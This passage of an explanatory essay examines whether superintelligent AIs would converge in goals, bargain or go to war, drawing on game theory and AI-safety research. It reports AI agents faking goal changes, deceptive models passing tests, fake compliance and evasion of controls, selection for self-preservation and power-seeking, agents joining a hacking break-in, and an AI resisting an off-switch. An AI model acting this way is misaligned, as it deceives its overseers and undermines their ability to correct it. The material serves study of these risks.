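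The third environment is extreme competition. Many agents compete for resources they need to survive, being slightly less competitive than nearby rivals is fatal, all have the same technology, and they don't cooperate to limit the competition. Suppose each agent gives a share *p* of its utility function to influencing others, for example by genuinely valuing loyalty to allies, and the rest to its original goal. Every day it plays a game with a random other agent, in which both gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They can reliably agree to cooperate only by showing each other that their utility functions favour it. An agent with *p* at 51 per cent is a slightly better ally than one at 50 per cent, so it gets more resources and survives. An agent at 52 per cent then has the same advantage over one at 51, and *p* rises towards 100 per cent.

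In the second environment, an agent can stop changing once a further concession would lose it more than it gains, and that point depends on what the agent originally wanted. In the third, an agent that stops early dies. This is why only extreme competition pushes agents towards nearly the same goal.

Even then, Miller and colleagues stress that convergence is only a possibility. One utility function might be best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies. The best function can also depend on what everyone else wants. Suppose pairs of agents compete for a prize worth 4. An aggressive agent takes the whole prize from a passive one, two passive agents split it evenly, and two aggressive agents fight and lose 3 each on average. When 40 per cent of agents are aggressive, both types earn an average of 1.2 per meeting, so neither drives out the other.

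Even if all the survivors ended up with the same utility function, they might still fight. Miller and colleagues expect convergence to help agents cooperate if the shared function values something they can pursue together, such as making paperclips, and to hinder cooperation if it values individual survival or wealth. A fight for survival is most likely to spread self-referring goals such as "that I survive". And if convergence did help the agents cooperate, they could agree to limit the competition, which would weaken the pressure making them alike.

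### Faked changes of goal

An agent that changes its goal to get better treatment would do better still if it could get the same treatment without really changing. If the agent in the earlier example only pretends to value keeping its word, it gains 10 when the pretence succeeds, compared with 7 for a genuine change. If it would lose 20 by being caught, pretending is the better choice whenever the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent. Bargaining therefore draws goals together only if agents can observe one another's goals and are hard to deceive about them.

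Miller and colleagues describe several ways agents could learn one another's goals. An agent could show others its code, or a group of agents could submit to a program that examines their code and reveals only their utility functions. Behaviour also reveals goals, since an agent would have to act against its own interests to mislead others. But an agent could sincerely change its goal and still deceive everyone, by first hiding a virus in itself that will later restore the old goal. The new version of the agent wouldn't want to change back, so it would have to search itself for traps left by its former self. Other agents would know about this possibility and trust the change less.

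The paper opens with a fictional story in which superintelligences distrust and fight one another before their goals converge. A paperclip-making AI gradually changes its goal to win over its programmers and then humanity. It later spreads into space and meets superintelligences from alien civilisations, which form coalitions and go to war over resources. As the members of a coalition get smarter, each expects its partners to find better ways of betraying it, so each spends much of its new wealth on changes that make it seem trustworthy, "falsely or not". Their goals become nearly the same only later, when competition has pushed them all to the edge of survival. The story is not evidence that events would go this way, but it shows that the paper does not present convergence as an alternative to war.

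Even without deliberate deception, selecting agents by how they appear can spread harmful traits. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) gave simulated models "beliefs", each with one score for how well it performs on a test and another for how much good it does. Only the test score affected which models the simulation copied. Some beliefs were benign, some were neutral, and some were deceptive, meaning harmful but able to test as well as the benign ones. When a tenth of the beliefs came from the deceptive group, harmful beliefs that tested well made up about 32 per cent of the final population. Part of that figure may come from scatter in the other two groups. Even so, selection on test scores removes neutral beliefs and keeps deceptive ones as readily as benign ones. Deception fell substantially only when Eicher combined mutation with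 tests that adapted and evaluators that improved. A superintelligence would be harder to test than these beliefs because it could study the test and plan around it.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model of AI systems that depend on people. When people can't evaluate the systems perfectly, weak penalties for selfish behaviour don't deter it, and very strong ones can make fake compliance or evasion more advantageous than real compliance. Real compliance has the advantage only between these extremes, and it can fade once the controls end. Lo and Zhao also cite earlier work in evolutionary game theory that found concern for others can survive competition when others can observe and return it. This supports both the mechanism that Miller and colleagues describe and their condition that goals be visible.

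### Selection for selfishness

Natural selection could change the mix of goals even if no agent ever rewrote its own goals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems meet biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Resemblance doesn't require reproduction, since developers can copy a successful design, as Microsoft did when it replaced Internet Explorer with a browser built on the same base as the rival browser Chrome.

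Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs whose behaviour spreads their own design at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it. In one of his examples, a company whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" competes with one whose AI has the rule "don't break the law". The first AI has more options and will tend to win business. He lists four traits that might evolve repeatedly in different systems, as eyes did in animals: being useful, merely appearing useful, preserving oneself and seeking power.

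These traits are mostly forms of conduct, or instrumental goals, so systems that share them could still have different final goals. Hendrycks expects variety to last because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI, and because a varied population copes better with change. He also warns that arms races could leave AIs "locked in perpetual conflict", because selfish agents exploit generous ones and then outnumber them.

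When he discusses cooperation, he is less pessimistic about how AIs would treat one another. He thinks they might help one another in the hope of being helped in return, or because groups whose members cooperate beat groups whose members don't. His main fear is that humans would be left out because they would have nothing to offer. But selection between groups also makes the rivalry between them fiercer. Chimpanzees, his example, are often generous within their own troop and merciless towards other troops. Whether two superintelligences would behave like members of the same troop depends on whether they need each other to succeed.

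Hendrycks relies heavily on analogies with animals, culture and markets. The result looks less certain in Lo and Zhao's model, where an AI system that helps people puts itself at a disadvantage and the benefit may go equally to selfish competitors. Helping can still spread if systems of the same type tend to fail together and people restore the helpful ones first. It dies out if people too often misjudge which systems helped, or if AI systems become able to restore themselves. Selection therefore need not favour selfishness while someone else controls which systems survive, but a superintelligence that could maintain and copy itself would be largely free of that control.

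### Whether harsh competition destroys values

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* describes a future in which competition eliminates every value that doesn't help an agent survive. In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that harsh competition has often produced variety instead. Many species of plankton coexist, for example, even though they compete fiercely in an ocean with few separate niches. Energy spent on one ability is not available for another, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses, which reduces its advantage.

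Millidge also argues that competition produced the human values that people fear it would destroy. Friendship helps animals that trade favours, curiosity helps them learn, and anger helps them punish cheats. Cooperation evolved separately in many groups of animals, so a society of AIs might develop values that humans would recognise.

He says this happens only if the agents have roughly equal power, something to gain from dealing with each other, good communication, a memory of past dealings and some way to deter cheating. They must also be too limited to calculate the best move every time. In his view, a rule such as "don't steal" is a shortcut for agents that can't work out exactly when stealing would benefit them.

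The last condition is the most doubtful for superintelligences. Millidge concedes that they might skip the shortcuts and keep calculating the best moment to betray one another, though they might conclude that the best moment is "never". He also says that an AI obsessed with paperclips and another obsessed with staplers would have less to trade than two humans with many interests. Other features of AI could make cooperation easier, such as the ability to read each other's code or merge into a single agent.

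In the online discussion of the talk, one commenter distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from being friendly because it is useful. People quickly drop useful habits when circumstances change, as when someone who has used one kind of appointment calendar for years switches to a better one. An agent that cooperates only because it is useful could abandon an ally just as easily. Millidge mostly agreed that no natural force reliably produces goodness. He still thought cooperation might be a common result of competition, though it might exclude humans and might not rest on anything people would call values.

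This objection matters for convergence because friendliness adopted for its usefulness is only an instrumental goal. Two superintelligences could cooperate for a very long time without their final goals becoming any more alike. Miller and colleagues' argument goes further because it gives an agent a reason to change its final goals, so that others need not fear it will stop being friendly when friendliness is no longer useful to it.

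### Selection for usefulness

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that current AI systems are in a struggle for survival. Living things have to maintain themselves or die, so natural selection gave them a drive to survive and compete for resources. AI systems produce answers for people, and users choose the systems they find useful. He thinks this selects for eagerness to please and would not create a wish to dominate. If he is right, two AIs would have no rivalry of their own, although their users' goals could still set them against each other.

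Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis for language models, but on different grounds from Miller and colleagues. An intelligent agent can't examine every possible plan. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. An agent therefore needs values to decide which plans are worth considering, and language models learn theirs from human writing, along with their knowledge. He concludes that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose using human flesh, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step. He doesn't expect these values to shrink to a single goal, because having many competing values helps an agent adapt.

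The argument about search shows that an intelligent agent needs some values to guide its attention, but not that those values must be humane. A chess program also ignores most possible moves, and its shortcuts concern only winning. An agent also doesn't have to list every obstacle before it sees that more computing power would help. Recent behaviour counts against Heylighen's confidence too. Lo and Zhao note that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking evaluation joined the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents didn't need a survival instinct to do this.

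### What the agents compete for

The main disagreement is about what makes an AI system succeed. Heylighen thinks systems succeed by satisfying users, which spreads human values in all their variety. Hendrycks replies, in effect, that appearing useful and being hard to switch off also help a system spread, and that companies under pressure will accept both. Millidge thinks systems succeed among equals by being good partners. Miller and colleagues agree that being a good partner is valuable, but they think extreme competition would leave almost no room for any other goal, while Millidge expects competition to keep producing specialists.

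Each of these answers could be right at a different stage. Today, users and companies decide which AI systems spread. A large population of self-sustaining AIs would be closer to the world Hendrycks or Millidge describes. Competition would become extreme only if those AIs ran short of resources and failed to limit their struggle for them.

Two superintelligences with a galaxy to divide are closest to the second environment, where agents change their goals only as far as doing so benefits them, though even that case doesn't fit them well. Suppose again that one wants as many happy minds as possible and the other wants happy minds to last. Each might rewrite itself to keep promises if the other could check the change, but they could keep promises without agreeing about minds. Earlier selection by users or companies is also unlikely to have removed the difference. A preference for many minds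 over lasting ones would hardly affect how well a system wrote software or won customers, so both preferences could survive until the two systems were powerful enough to act on them.

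## How much a remaining difference in goals matters

A preference for many minds and a preference for lasting ones can be stated in nearly the same words, but they can lead to very different worlds. Suppose a store of energy can support a million years of conscious life, divided among any number of minds. One superintelligence counts every mind that lives for at least a year, so it would create a million minds that live for a year each. Another counts only minds that live for at least a thousand years, so it would create a thousand of them. The first would value the other's plan a thousandth as much as its own, and the second would give the other's plan no value at all. A third that wanted the largest total number of years lived would consider both plans perfect.

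Two agents can have goals that look almost the same and still rate each other's preferred worlds far below their own. Goal overlap, or *v*, is how good an agent finds a world run wholly by the other, on a scale where a world it runs itself scores 1 and a worthless world scores 0. The two agents can have different values of *v*, as in the example, where it is 0.001 for the first agent and 0 for the second. It can also be negative, for instance if an agent that hates suffering has a rival that would fill the galaxy with it.

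A similar quantity appears in a model of companies or countries racing to build the first powerful AI. According to *AI race*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, each team in the model scores 1 − *e* if another team wins, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the others, so goal overlap is 1 − *e*. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more enmity can make a disaster more likely, because teams skimp on safety to finish first. Low overlap can therefore do harm even if nobody fights. The effect is strongest when taking risks matters more than skill.

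### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that strong optimisation turns a small difference in how two goals are specified into a low *v*. Optimisation here means searching for the world that scores highest by some utility function, and a superintelligence could search extremely widely. Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile in this way. An agent with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one superb experience for ever. An agent that lacked only the wish for contact with reality might keep everyone in a pleasant illusion, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

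The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the argument behind these examples in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Two utility functions may rank familiar worlds in much the same order, but a superintelligence searches a far larger space of possible worlds, where the correlation between the two functions may disappear. If it does, we can't infer anything about a world's score on the second function from its being the best possible on the first. An agent with the second function should then expect a world about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which is close to worthless for most goals. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because it leaves open when and why the correlation disappears.

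Mathematical work fills some of the gap. It usually concerns a human designer and an AI, but the results compare two utility functions, so they apply to any two agents that hold them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People score the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains crash. The AI gives the first three settings the same scores as people do, but it scores the crash at 1 and so chooses it. For the people, *v* is therefore 0. For the AI, *v* is 0.9, because that is its score for the setting people like best.

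Cross and colleagues also prove a more general result for worlds that can vary continuously. The best world by one utility function can be the worst by another, no matter how rarely the two disagree or how small their disagreement usually is. The proof constructs the second function by adding a very thin spike to the first at its lowest point. They acknowledge that such a function is unnatural. The theorem shows that disastrous near-copies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one.

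The theorem limits how often two agents disagree by much, but not how much they disagree in the rare cases. A stricter kind of closeness, which limits their disagreement about every possible world, rules out disaster. Suppose the first agent scores its favourite world at 1, and the two agents' scores for any possible world never differ by more than 0.05. The second agent then scores that world at 0.95 or more, and its own favourite at least as high. The first agent must therefore score the second's favourite at 0.90 or more. For *v* to be low, the agents must rate at least one possible world very differently, and one of them has to find it.

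Giving different weight to the same good things can have a large or a small effect. Suppose one agent cares twice as much about art as about science, and another cares twice as much about science. How much this matters depends on what the world allows:

- **A fixed budget.** If each unit of art costs one unit of science, the first agent makes only art and the second makes only science. Each rates the other's world half as highly as its own, so *v* is 0.5.
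- **Rising costs.** If the last bit of art costs a great deal of science, and the reverse, both agents choose a mixture. With limits in the shape of a quarter circle, *v* is 0.8.
- **No trade-off.** If both can have all the art and science they want, they choose the same world and *v* is 1.

If one agent weighted art and science 51 to 49 and the other 49 to 51, each would still spend a fixed budget entirely on the one it preferred, producing one world of pure art and one of pure science. But *v* would be about 0.96, because each agent would value the other's choice almost as much as its own. Two superintelligences could therefore want physically unrelated worlds and still have little to fight about.

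Leaving a goal out altogether is more dangerous. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which pursuing an incomplete version of a person's goals leads to unlimited losses. Cross and colleagues show that including every goal isn't always enough. In their example, a restaurant's AI pursues both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but it may weigh them so differently from the owner that it gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

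Another small error is to value a means for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward for reaching its goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If a state it passes through on the way to the goal also earns a twentieth of that reward, the agent does best by staying there forever. A second agent that had the same final goal but placed no value on that earlier state would find this result almost useless.

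When an agent pursues an imperfect measure of the true goal, the effect of stronger optimisation depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how common extreme errors are with how common extreme values of the true goal are. If extreme values of the goal are more common, a world that scores very highly on the measure probably does so because it is good, and further optimisation remains useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first stops helping and then makes things worse.

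Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) explain in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* why skill can make the problem worse. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent avoids catastrophe only if its goal contains an enormous amount of information about what its designer wants. The goal must identify a great many good outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. They also show that an imperfect goal can produce good results if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard.

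Marklund and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but the values of different clusters remain independent. Real preferences are more regular. Someone who likes a forest will probably also like a slightly larger forest, and an agent that has learned the first preference can guess the second. The theorem makes fragility easier to understand, but it doesn't show that two superintelligences trained on much the same human writing would have a low *v*.

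A good outcome can also be rare among all possible outcomes and still be likely if someone aims for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to flight. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. In the same way, one superintelligence might highly value a world shaped by another if the other was trying to achieve even part of what the first wanted.

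### Fragility among humans

The argument for fragility isn't limited to machines, and Carlsmith asks what it implies about people. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition or a pleasant illusion, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and belong to the same communities. With unlimited power, though, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about exactly which kind of experience is most pleasant, and each group would then consider the others' ideal universe a waste.

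Carlsmith uses Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then run to opposite ends of the map. Almost everyone agrees that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good. These ordinary cases shaped all the systems, so agreement about them is poor evidence that the systems would agree on what to do with a galaxy.

Reflection might bring people's values back into agreement, but Carlsmith finds this assumption convenient and so far undefended. The AI researcher Nate Soares expects an early AI's mind to be a tangle of conflicting parts, so its final goals would depend on accidents in how it resolved those conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds are also tangled, so two people who start with similar values could resolve their inner conflicts differently.

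Taken to its limit, the argument would lead each person to trust nobody else with the future, not even their later self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans, even with absolute power, would create a far better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would. He also points out that societies have never relied on everyone having exactly the same utility function. They rely partly on checks and balances, which keep any one person from gaining absolute power.

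A balance of power doesn't help someone who has no share in it. Carlsmith notes that a universe divided between AIs that make staples and AIs that make thumbtacks may be little better for humans than one full of paperclips. But a commenter on his essay objected to the idea that every additional agent with different values makes a person worse off. Each newborn child reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million people to one of 8 billion for that reason.

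Fragility and divergence on reflection are separate claims. People with quite different starting values might all settle on one goal after enough thought, even though an agent with a slightly different goal would ruin the future for them. Or people might settle on many different goals but still consider one another's goals fairly good. Only the two claims together imply that most people would regard one another's ideal futures as nearly worthless.

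The standard picture also assumes that the agents care only about the final state of the universe and always want more of what they value. A superintelligence might instead follow some rules for their own sake, care mostly about the near future, or get almost everything it wants from a small amount of matter. A slight error in its idea of honesty might then hardly ever matter. It might also care about other agents getting what they want. If it gave a fifth of its total weight to a rival's satisfaction, *v* would be at least 0.2, as long as it didn't dislike the rival's world for other reasons.

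### Giving in or fighting

Some people infer from a low *v* that superintelligences would fight until only one is left. On this view, a superintelligence that makes plastic paperclips and one that makes metal ones must eventually fight to the death, because only one of them can fill the universe with its preferred kind. Even a program and its updated version would be mortal enemies if the update changed the preferred colour from red to blue.

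This argument assumes that each agent must either win or accept the other's rule. A simple calculation, offered as an illustration and not as a result from the literature, shows when an agent with only those two options should give in. Let *p* be its chance of winning a war and *c* the cost of the war to it, on the same scale as *v*. If it gives in, it gets *v*. If it fights, it gets 1 with probability *p* and *v* otherwise, and it pays *c* either way:

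*p* + (1 − *p*)*v* − *c*

Giving in is better than fighting when *v*, the value an agent places on its rival's world, is greater than 1 − *c*/*p*, where *c* is the cost of war and *p* is the agent's chance of winning. For an agent with an even chance of winning and a war cost of 0.1, the threshold is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. If it rates its rival's world at 0.9, giving in is worth 0.9 and fighting 0.85. If it rates that world at 0.5, giving in is worth 0.5 and fighting 0.65.

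The threshold changes a lot with the cost of war and the chance of winning:

| Cost of war (*c*) | Threshold if *p* = 0.2 | Threshold if *p* = 0.5 | Threshold if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | below 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | below 0 | 0 | 0.44 |

A weak agent facing a ruinous war should give in even if it thinks its rival's world would be worthless. An agent that was certain to win without losses should give in only if *v* were 1, so even a very small difference in goals would give it enough reason to take over. Value fragility therefore matters most when victory is uncertain or would bring heavy losses, because an agent that can win easily has a reason to seize power whether or not values are fragile.

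But the agents could also divide what they are fighting over. Suppose each agent's score rises in proportion to the share of the universe it runs. An even split gives each agent 0.5 from its own half and 0.5*v* from the other half. A war with even odds gives each the same amount on average, minus *c*. Both agents therefore do better by *c* if they divide the universe, whatever the value of *v*, even if it is 0, as it is for the makers of plastic and metal paperclips. This holds as long as *c* is above 0 and the division lasts.

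### What makes a compromise valuable

Many compromises would be better than war even if war did no damage and used no resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two groups racing to control a powerful AI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to eliminate the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group values total victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so if both are equally likely to win, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

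Suppose the ecologists care most about the variety of species and about large, majestic animals. The welfarists could remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with the insects that the ecologists would miss least, and could replace some others with robots or simulations that don't suffer. The ecologists might find this about 60 per cent as good as victory. Each side would then be sure of getting 60 per cent of the value of victory, rather than the 50 per cent it could expect on average from fighting.

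Tomasik plots the possible deals as a curve, with one group's score on each axis. A winner-takes-all contest is a gamble between the two ends of the curve, so its average result lies on the straight line between them. If the curve bulges above that line (a concave frontier), some deals give both groups more than the contest does on average. In his example formula, the ecologists' score is 100 minus one-hundredth of the square of the welfarists' score, so when the welfarists get 60, the ecologists can get up to 64.

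The stronger side will usually get more. If the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, they expect 80 from the contest and the welfarists expect 20. One standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In Tomasik's example, this gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34. The welfarists still get much less than half of what they want, but both sides do better than by fighting.

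The bulge comes from diminishing returns. Each group can satisfy its most important wishes first, so it gains less from each additional share of resources than from the one before. If an agent's score is the square root of its share, half the universe is worth about 0.71 to it, compared with 0.5 for an even chance of winning everything. Suppose *v* is 0 and war would lower its score by 0.1, so that fighting is worth 0.4. It would then accept any share above 16 per cent, whereas an agent whose score rose in proportion to its share would demand 40 per cent.

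Some agents might be much easier to satisfy. Tomasik suggests that many people who care only about themselves would be content with one immortal copy, or perhaps five or ten in case of accidents. Someone like this with a one-in-a-million chance of ruling the galaxy should gladly trade that chance for a reliable promise of a single planet. Even if only one side dislikes risk, a deal is usually possible, as when a cautious homeowner buys insurance from a company that can easily bear the loss.

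When two goals completely exclude each other and each side values resources in proportion to their amount, compromise has no benefit except avoiding the losses of war. Tomasik points out that a paperclip maker with a two-thirds chance of victory would be indifferent between fighting a war without losses and receiving two thirds of the resources for certain. The makers of plastic and metal paperclips are in this position, which is part of why the example is vivid.

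Increasing returns make compromise harder. Tomasik describes an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and thinks that doubling the brain's size makes it four times as valuable. If the whole universe is worth 1 to this agent, half is worth only 0.25, so it would prefer an even chance of getting everything. If a war with even odds lowered each side's expected value by 0.1, the agent would fight unless it was offered more than 63 per cent of the universe, so no division could satisfy two such agents. They could still toss a coin for the whole universe, which would be worth 0.5 to each, compared with 0.4 for a war. But the loser would have to hand over everything while it was still strong enough to fight. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

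### Self-referring and compatible goals

Agents with the same self-referring goal can have no goal overlap. Carlsmith's example is two complete egoists, Bob, who wants good things for Bob, and Sally, who wants good things for Sally. Each would regard the other's victory as a complete defeat. If both just wanted paperclips to exist, it wouldn't matter to either of them who won, and *v* would be 1.

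When two agents have self-referring goals, the difficulty of compromise depends on whether both can have what they want for themselves. If each wants to survive, both can succeed, even if neither cares at all about the other. If each wants to rule everything, at most one can succeed. An agent that wants as much territory as possible for itself falls between these cases, because it could accept part of the galaxy.

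Conversely, agents with very different goals may get along because they need different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, a paperclip maker wants planets with iron and carbon for steel, while an agent that wants happy simulated minds needs stars for energy. If each began with half the planets and half the stars, both could gain by trading. Agents can also gain by sharing materials. If paperclips fit inside staples, a staple maker could include some with little sacrifice in return for a larger share of the resources, and both would get more of what they want.

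The superintelligences that disagree about happy minds might also prefer different stars. The one that wants minds to last might choose small, dim stars, which can burn for trillions of years. The one that wants as many minds as possible might choose the largest stars, which give off enormous amounts of energy but burn out within a few million years. Each might see almost no value in a galaxy the other controlled and still prefer dividing the galaxies to fighting over them, unless it feared that the other would use its share to prepare an attack.

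## How distrust leads rational agents into conflict

Two superintelligences that fear each other still have a reason to seek a settlement, because a war would destroy some of what they are fighting over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight when they know this in advance. He argues that even when leaders expect to gain more from a war than they lose, which is how many historians explain most wars, both sides would do better to agree on the same final outcome without fighting. The lack of a world government to stop wars explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would choose a costly war over a deal that both prefer.

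### The range of possible bargains

In the simplest version of the puzzle, two agents, A and B, divide a stock of resources. If they fought over the whole stock, A would win with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* whatever the outcome. If each cares only about its own share, war is worth *p* − *c* to A and 1 − *p* − *c* to B. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *c* to fighting. B prefers peace as long as A's share is below *p* + *c*, since B then keeps more than 1 − *p* − *c*. Any division that gives A between *p* − *c* and *p* + *c* is therefore better for both than war. For example, if A has a 60 per cent chance of winning and each side would lose a tenth of the stock's value by fighting, both prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 per cent.

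As an illustration, we can add goal overlap, which Fearon's model doesn't include. Let *v* measure it as the value each agent places on a world run by the other, and assume *v* is the same for both. If A gets a share *x*, it scores *x* for its own part and (1 − *x*)*v* for B's part. Its expected score from war is *p* + (1 − *p*)*v* − *c*. A prefers the split to war whenever *x* is above *p* − *c*/(1 − *v*), and by the same reasoning B prefers it whenever *x* is below *p* + *c*/(1 − *v*).

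With even odds and a cost of 0.1, the range for A's share runs from 40 to 60 per cent when *v* is 0, from 30 to 70 when it is 0.5, and from 10 to 90 when it is 0.75. At 0.8, the threshold for giving in, the range covers every possible division. A range remains even when the agents hate each other's worlds. If each valued its own world at 1 and the other's at −1, A's share could still be anything from 45 to 55 per cent.

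A difference in goals, however large, is therefore not enough to explain a war that is costly to both sides. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that this reasoning can support even a very large concession. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy a fifth of the stock. War is then worth 72 per cent of the stock to A and 8 per cent to B. If B hands over 72 per cent, A does as well as it would by fighting, and B keeps 28 per cent. B should make the concession because it gains the fifth that war would have destroyed.

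A peaceful settlement can still be very bad for the weaker side. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models a bargain between humans and an AI that gives some weight to human welfare, much as an agent would if its goals partly overlapped with its rival's. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. If the AI could impose heavy losses on humans, humans might accept a deal that left them worse off than if the AI had never existed.

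### Private information

The agents therefore end up in costly conflict only if something stops them from finding a bargain in the range or from relying on it. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton extends Fearon's list of causes to advanced AI systems and argues that, apart from a few implausible cases, the list is complete for agents that maximise expected utility. The first cause is private information about strength or willingness to fight.

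Suppose B doesn't know whether A is weak, with a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, or strong, with an 80 per cent chance. They share no goals, and fighting would lose each side the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stock. A weak A would accept 40 per cent of the stock, but a strong A would demand 70. If B offers 70 per cent, it is sure to keep 30. If B offers 40 per cent, it keeps 60 if A is weak, but a strong A fights, and the war is worth only 10 per cent to B. If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is strong, the low offer is worth 45 per cent on average, compared with 30 for the high offer. A rational B therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

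If A is strong, it would like to warn B, but a weak A would give the same warning to get a better deal. Proving its strength would help a strong A, but doing so can be dangerous. Clifton describes an agent with a weakness that its rival could exploit if the agent revealed everything about itself.

Agents whose goals overlap have less reason to gamble. In the example, B makes the low offer if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below 60 per cent. If *v* is 0.5, that limit falls to about 43 per cent, because B gains less from keeping a larger share but still suffers the full damage of a war. If *v* is 0.875 or more, B has no need to gamble, because even a strong A would accept a share of zero rather than fight.

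Agents can also fail to agree because both are too optimistic about winning. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, B thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the stock by fighting. A then expects 60 per cent of the stock from war and B expects 50 per cent, so together they want 110 per cent of it. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Benchmarks are of little use in predicting who would win a war, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Two superintelligences would assess each other better than humans could, but they too would have no record of such wars.

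Powell doubts that private information explains the longest wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually knew each other's strength and resolve well. More information can also make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew surer of his aims. Superintelligences might learn each other's strength very quickly, so a long war between them would probably have another cause.

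### Promises that an agent would later break

Two agents may know everything about each other and still fight because neither can rely on the other's promises. This can happen when power is shifting between them. Suppose A and B divide one unit of resources this year and another next year, and each cares only about its own share. Each side loses 0.1 units if they go to war in either year, and the winner of a war this year also gets next year's unit. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war now but only a 30 per cent chance next year.

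Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.1, or 1.5, to A. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole unit this year, worth 1. Next year B will need to offer only 0.2, because war will then be worth no more than that to A. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so A attacks. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 80 per cent in both years, which would be worth 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 1.5 and 0.3 from war. But B would have no reason to keep to the deal once it became the stronger side.

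A slower change makes waiting more attractive to A. If A's chance of winning fell only to 70 per cent, B would still have to offer 0.6 next year, so A could get up to 1.6 by waiting. Preventing an attack may require a large overlap in goals. With the original fall to 30 per cent, A would attack unless *v* was above about 0.83, even if B offered everything it had this year.

Powell finds the same mechanism behind three kinds of war. A declining state may attack before its rival grows stronger. When striking first gives an advantage, a state may attack because waiting could suddenly worsen its chances. Two states may also fail to divide something, such as high ground, that would make its owner stronger in the next dispute. The superintelligences that want to divide the stars might face this third problem, since a star that powers happy minds could also power weapons.

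Goldstein gives reasons to expect sudden shifts in power with AI. More computing power makes AI systems more capable, new abilities can appear abruptly, and a system that improves AI might speed up its own improvement. He is writing about humans and AI, but two AIs that improved at different speeds would face the same problem. An agreement to limit self-improvement might not help if each concession weakened the side that made it. Goldstein makes this point about an off-switch, since an AI that accepts one in a peace deal has less power to resist when humans later ask for more concessions.

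Some disputes look impossible to settle because the prize, such as a throne or a holy site, can't be divided. Fearon accepts this as a possible cause of war but finds it less convincing than other explanations, since rivals can usually take turns, draw lots or offer something else in return. Powell treats it as another case of rivals being unable to trust each other's promises, since the loser of a lottery, or of a coin toss for the whole universe, might refuse to hand over the prize.

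Finally, peace can consume a lot of resources if both sides have to stay armed. Powell notes that a state may prefer fighting one war to funding deterrence forever. This could matter for agents that plan billions of years ahead. If guarding the border would take 15 per cent of each agent's resources and a war would take 10 per cent, both might choose war, even if they were equally strong and had perfect information. Disarming would spare both agents these losses, but each would have to trust the other's promise to disarm.

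### Incompatible demands

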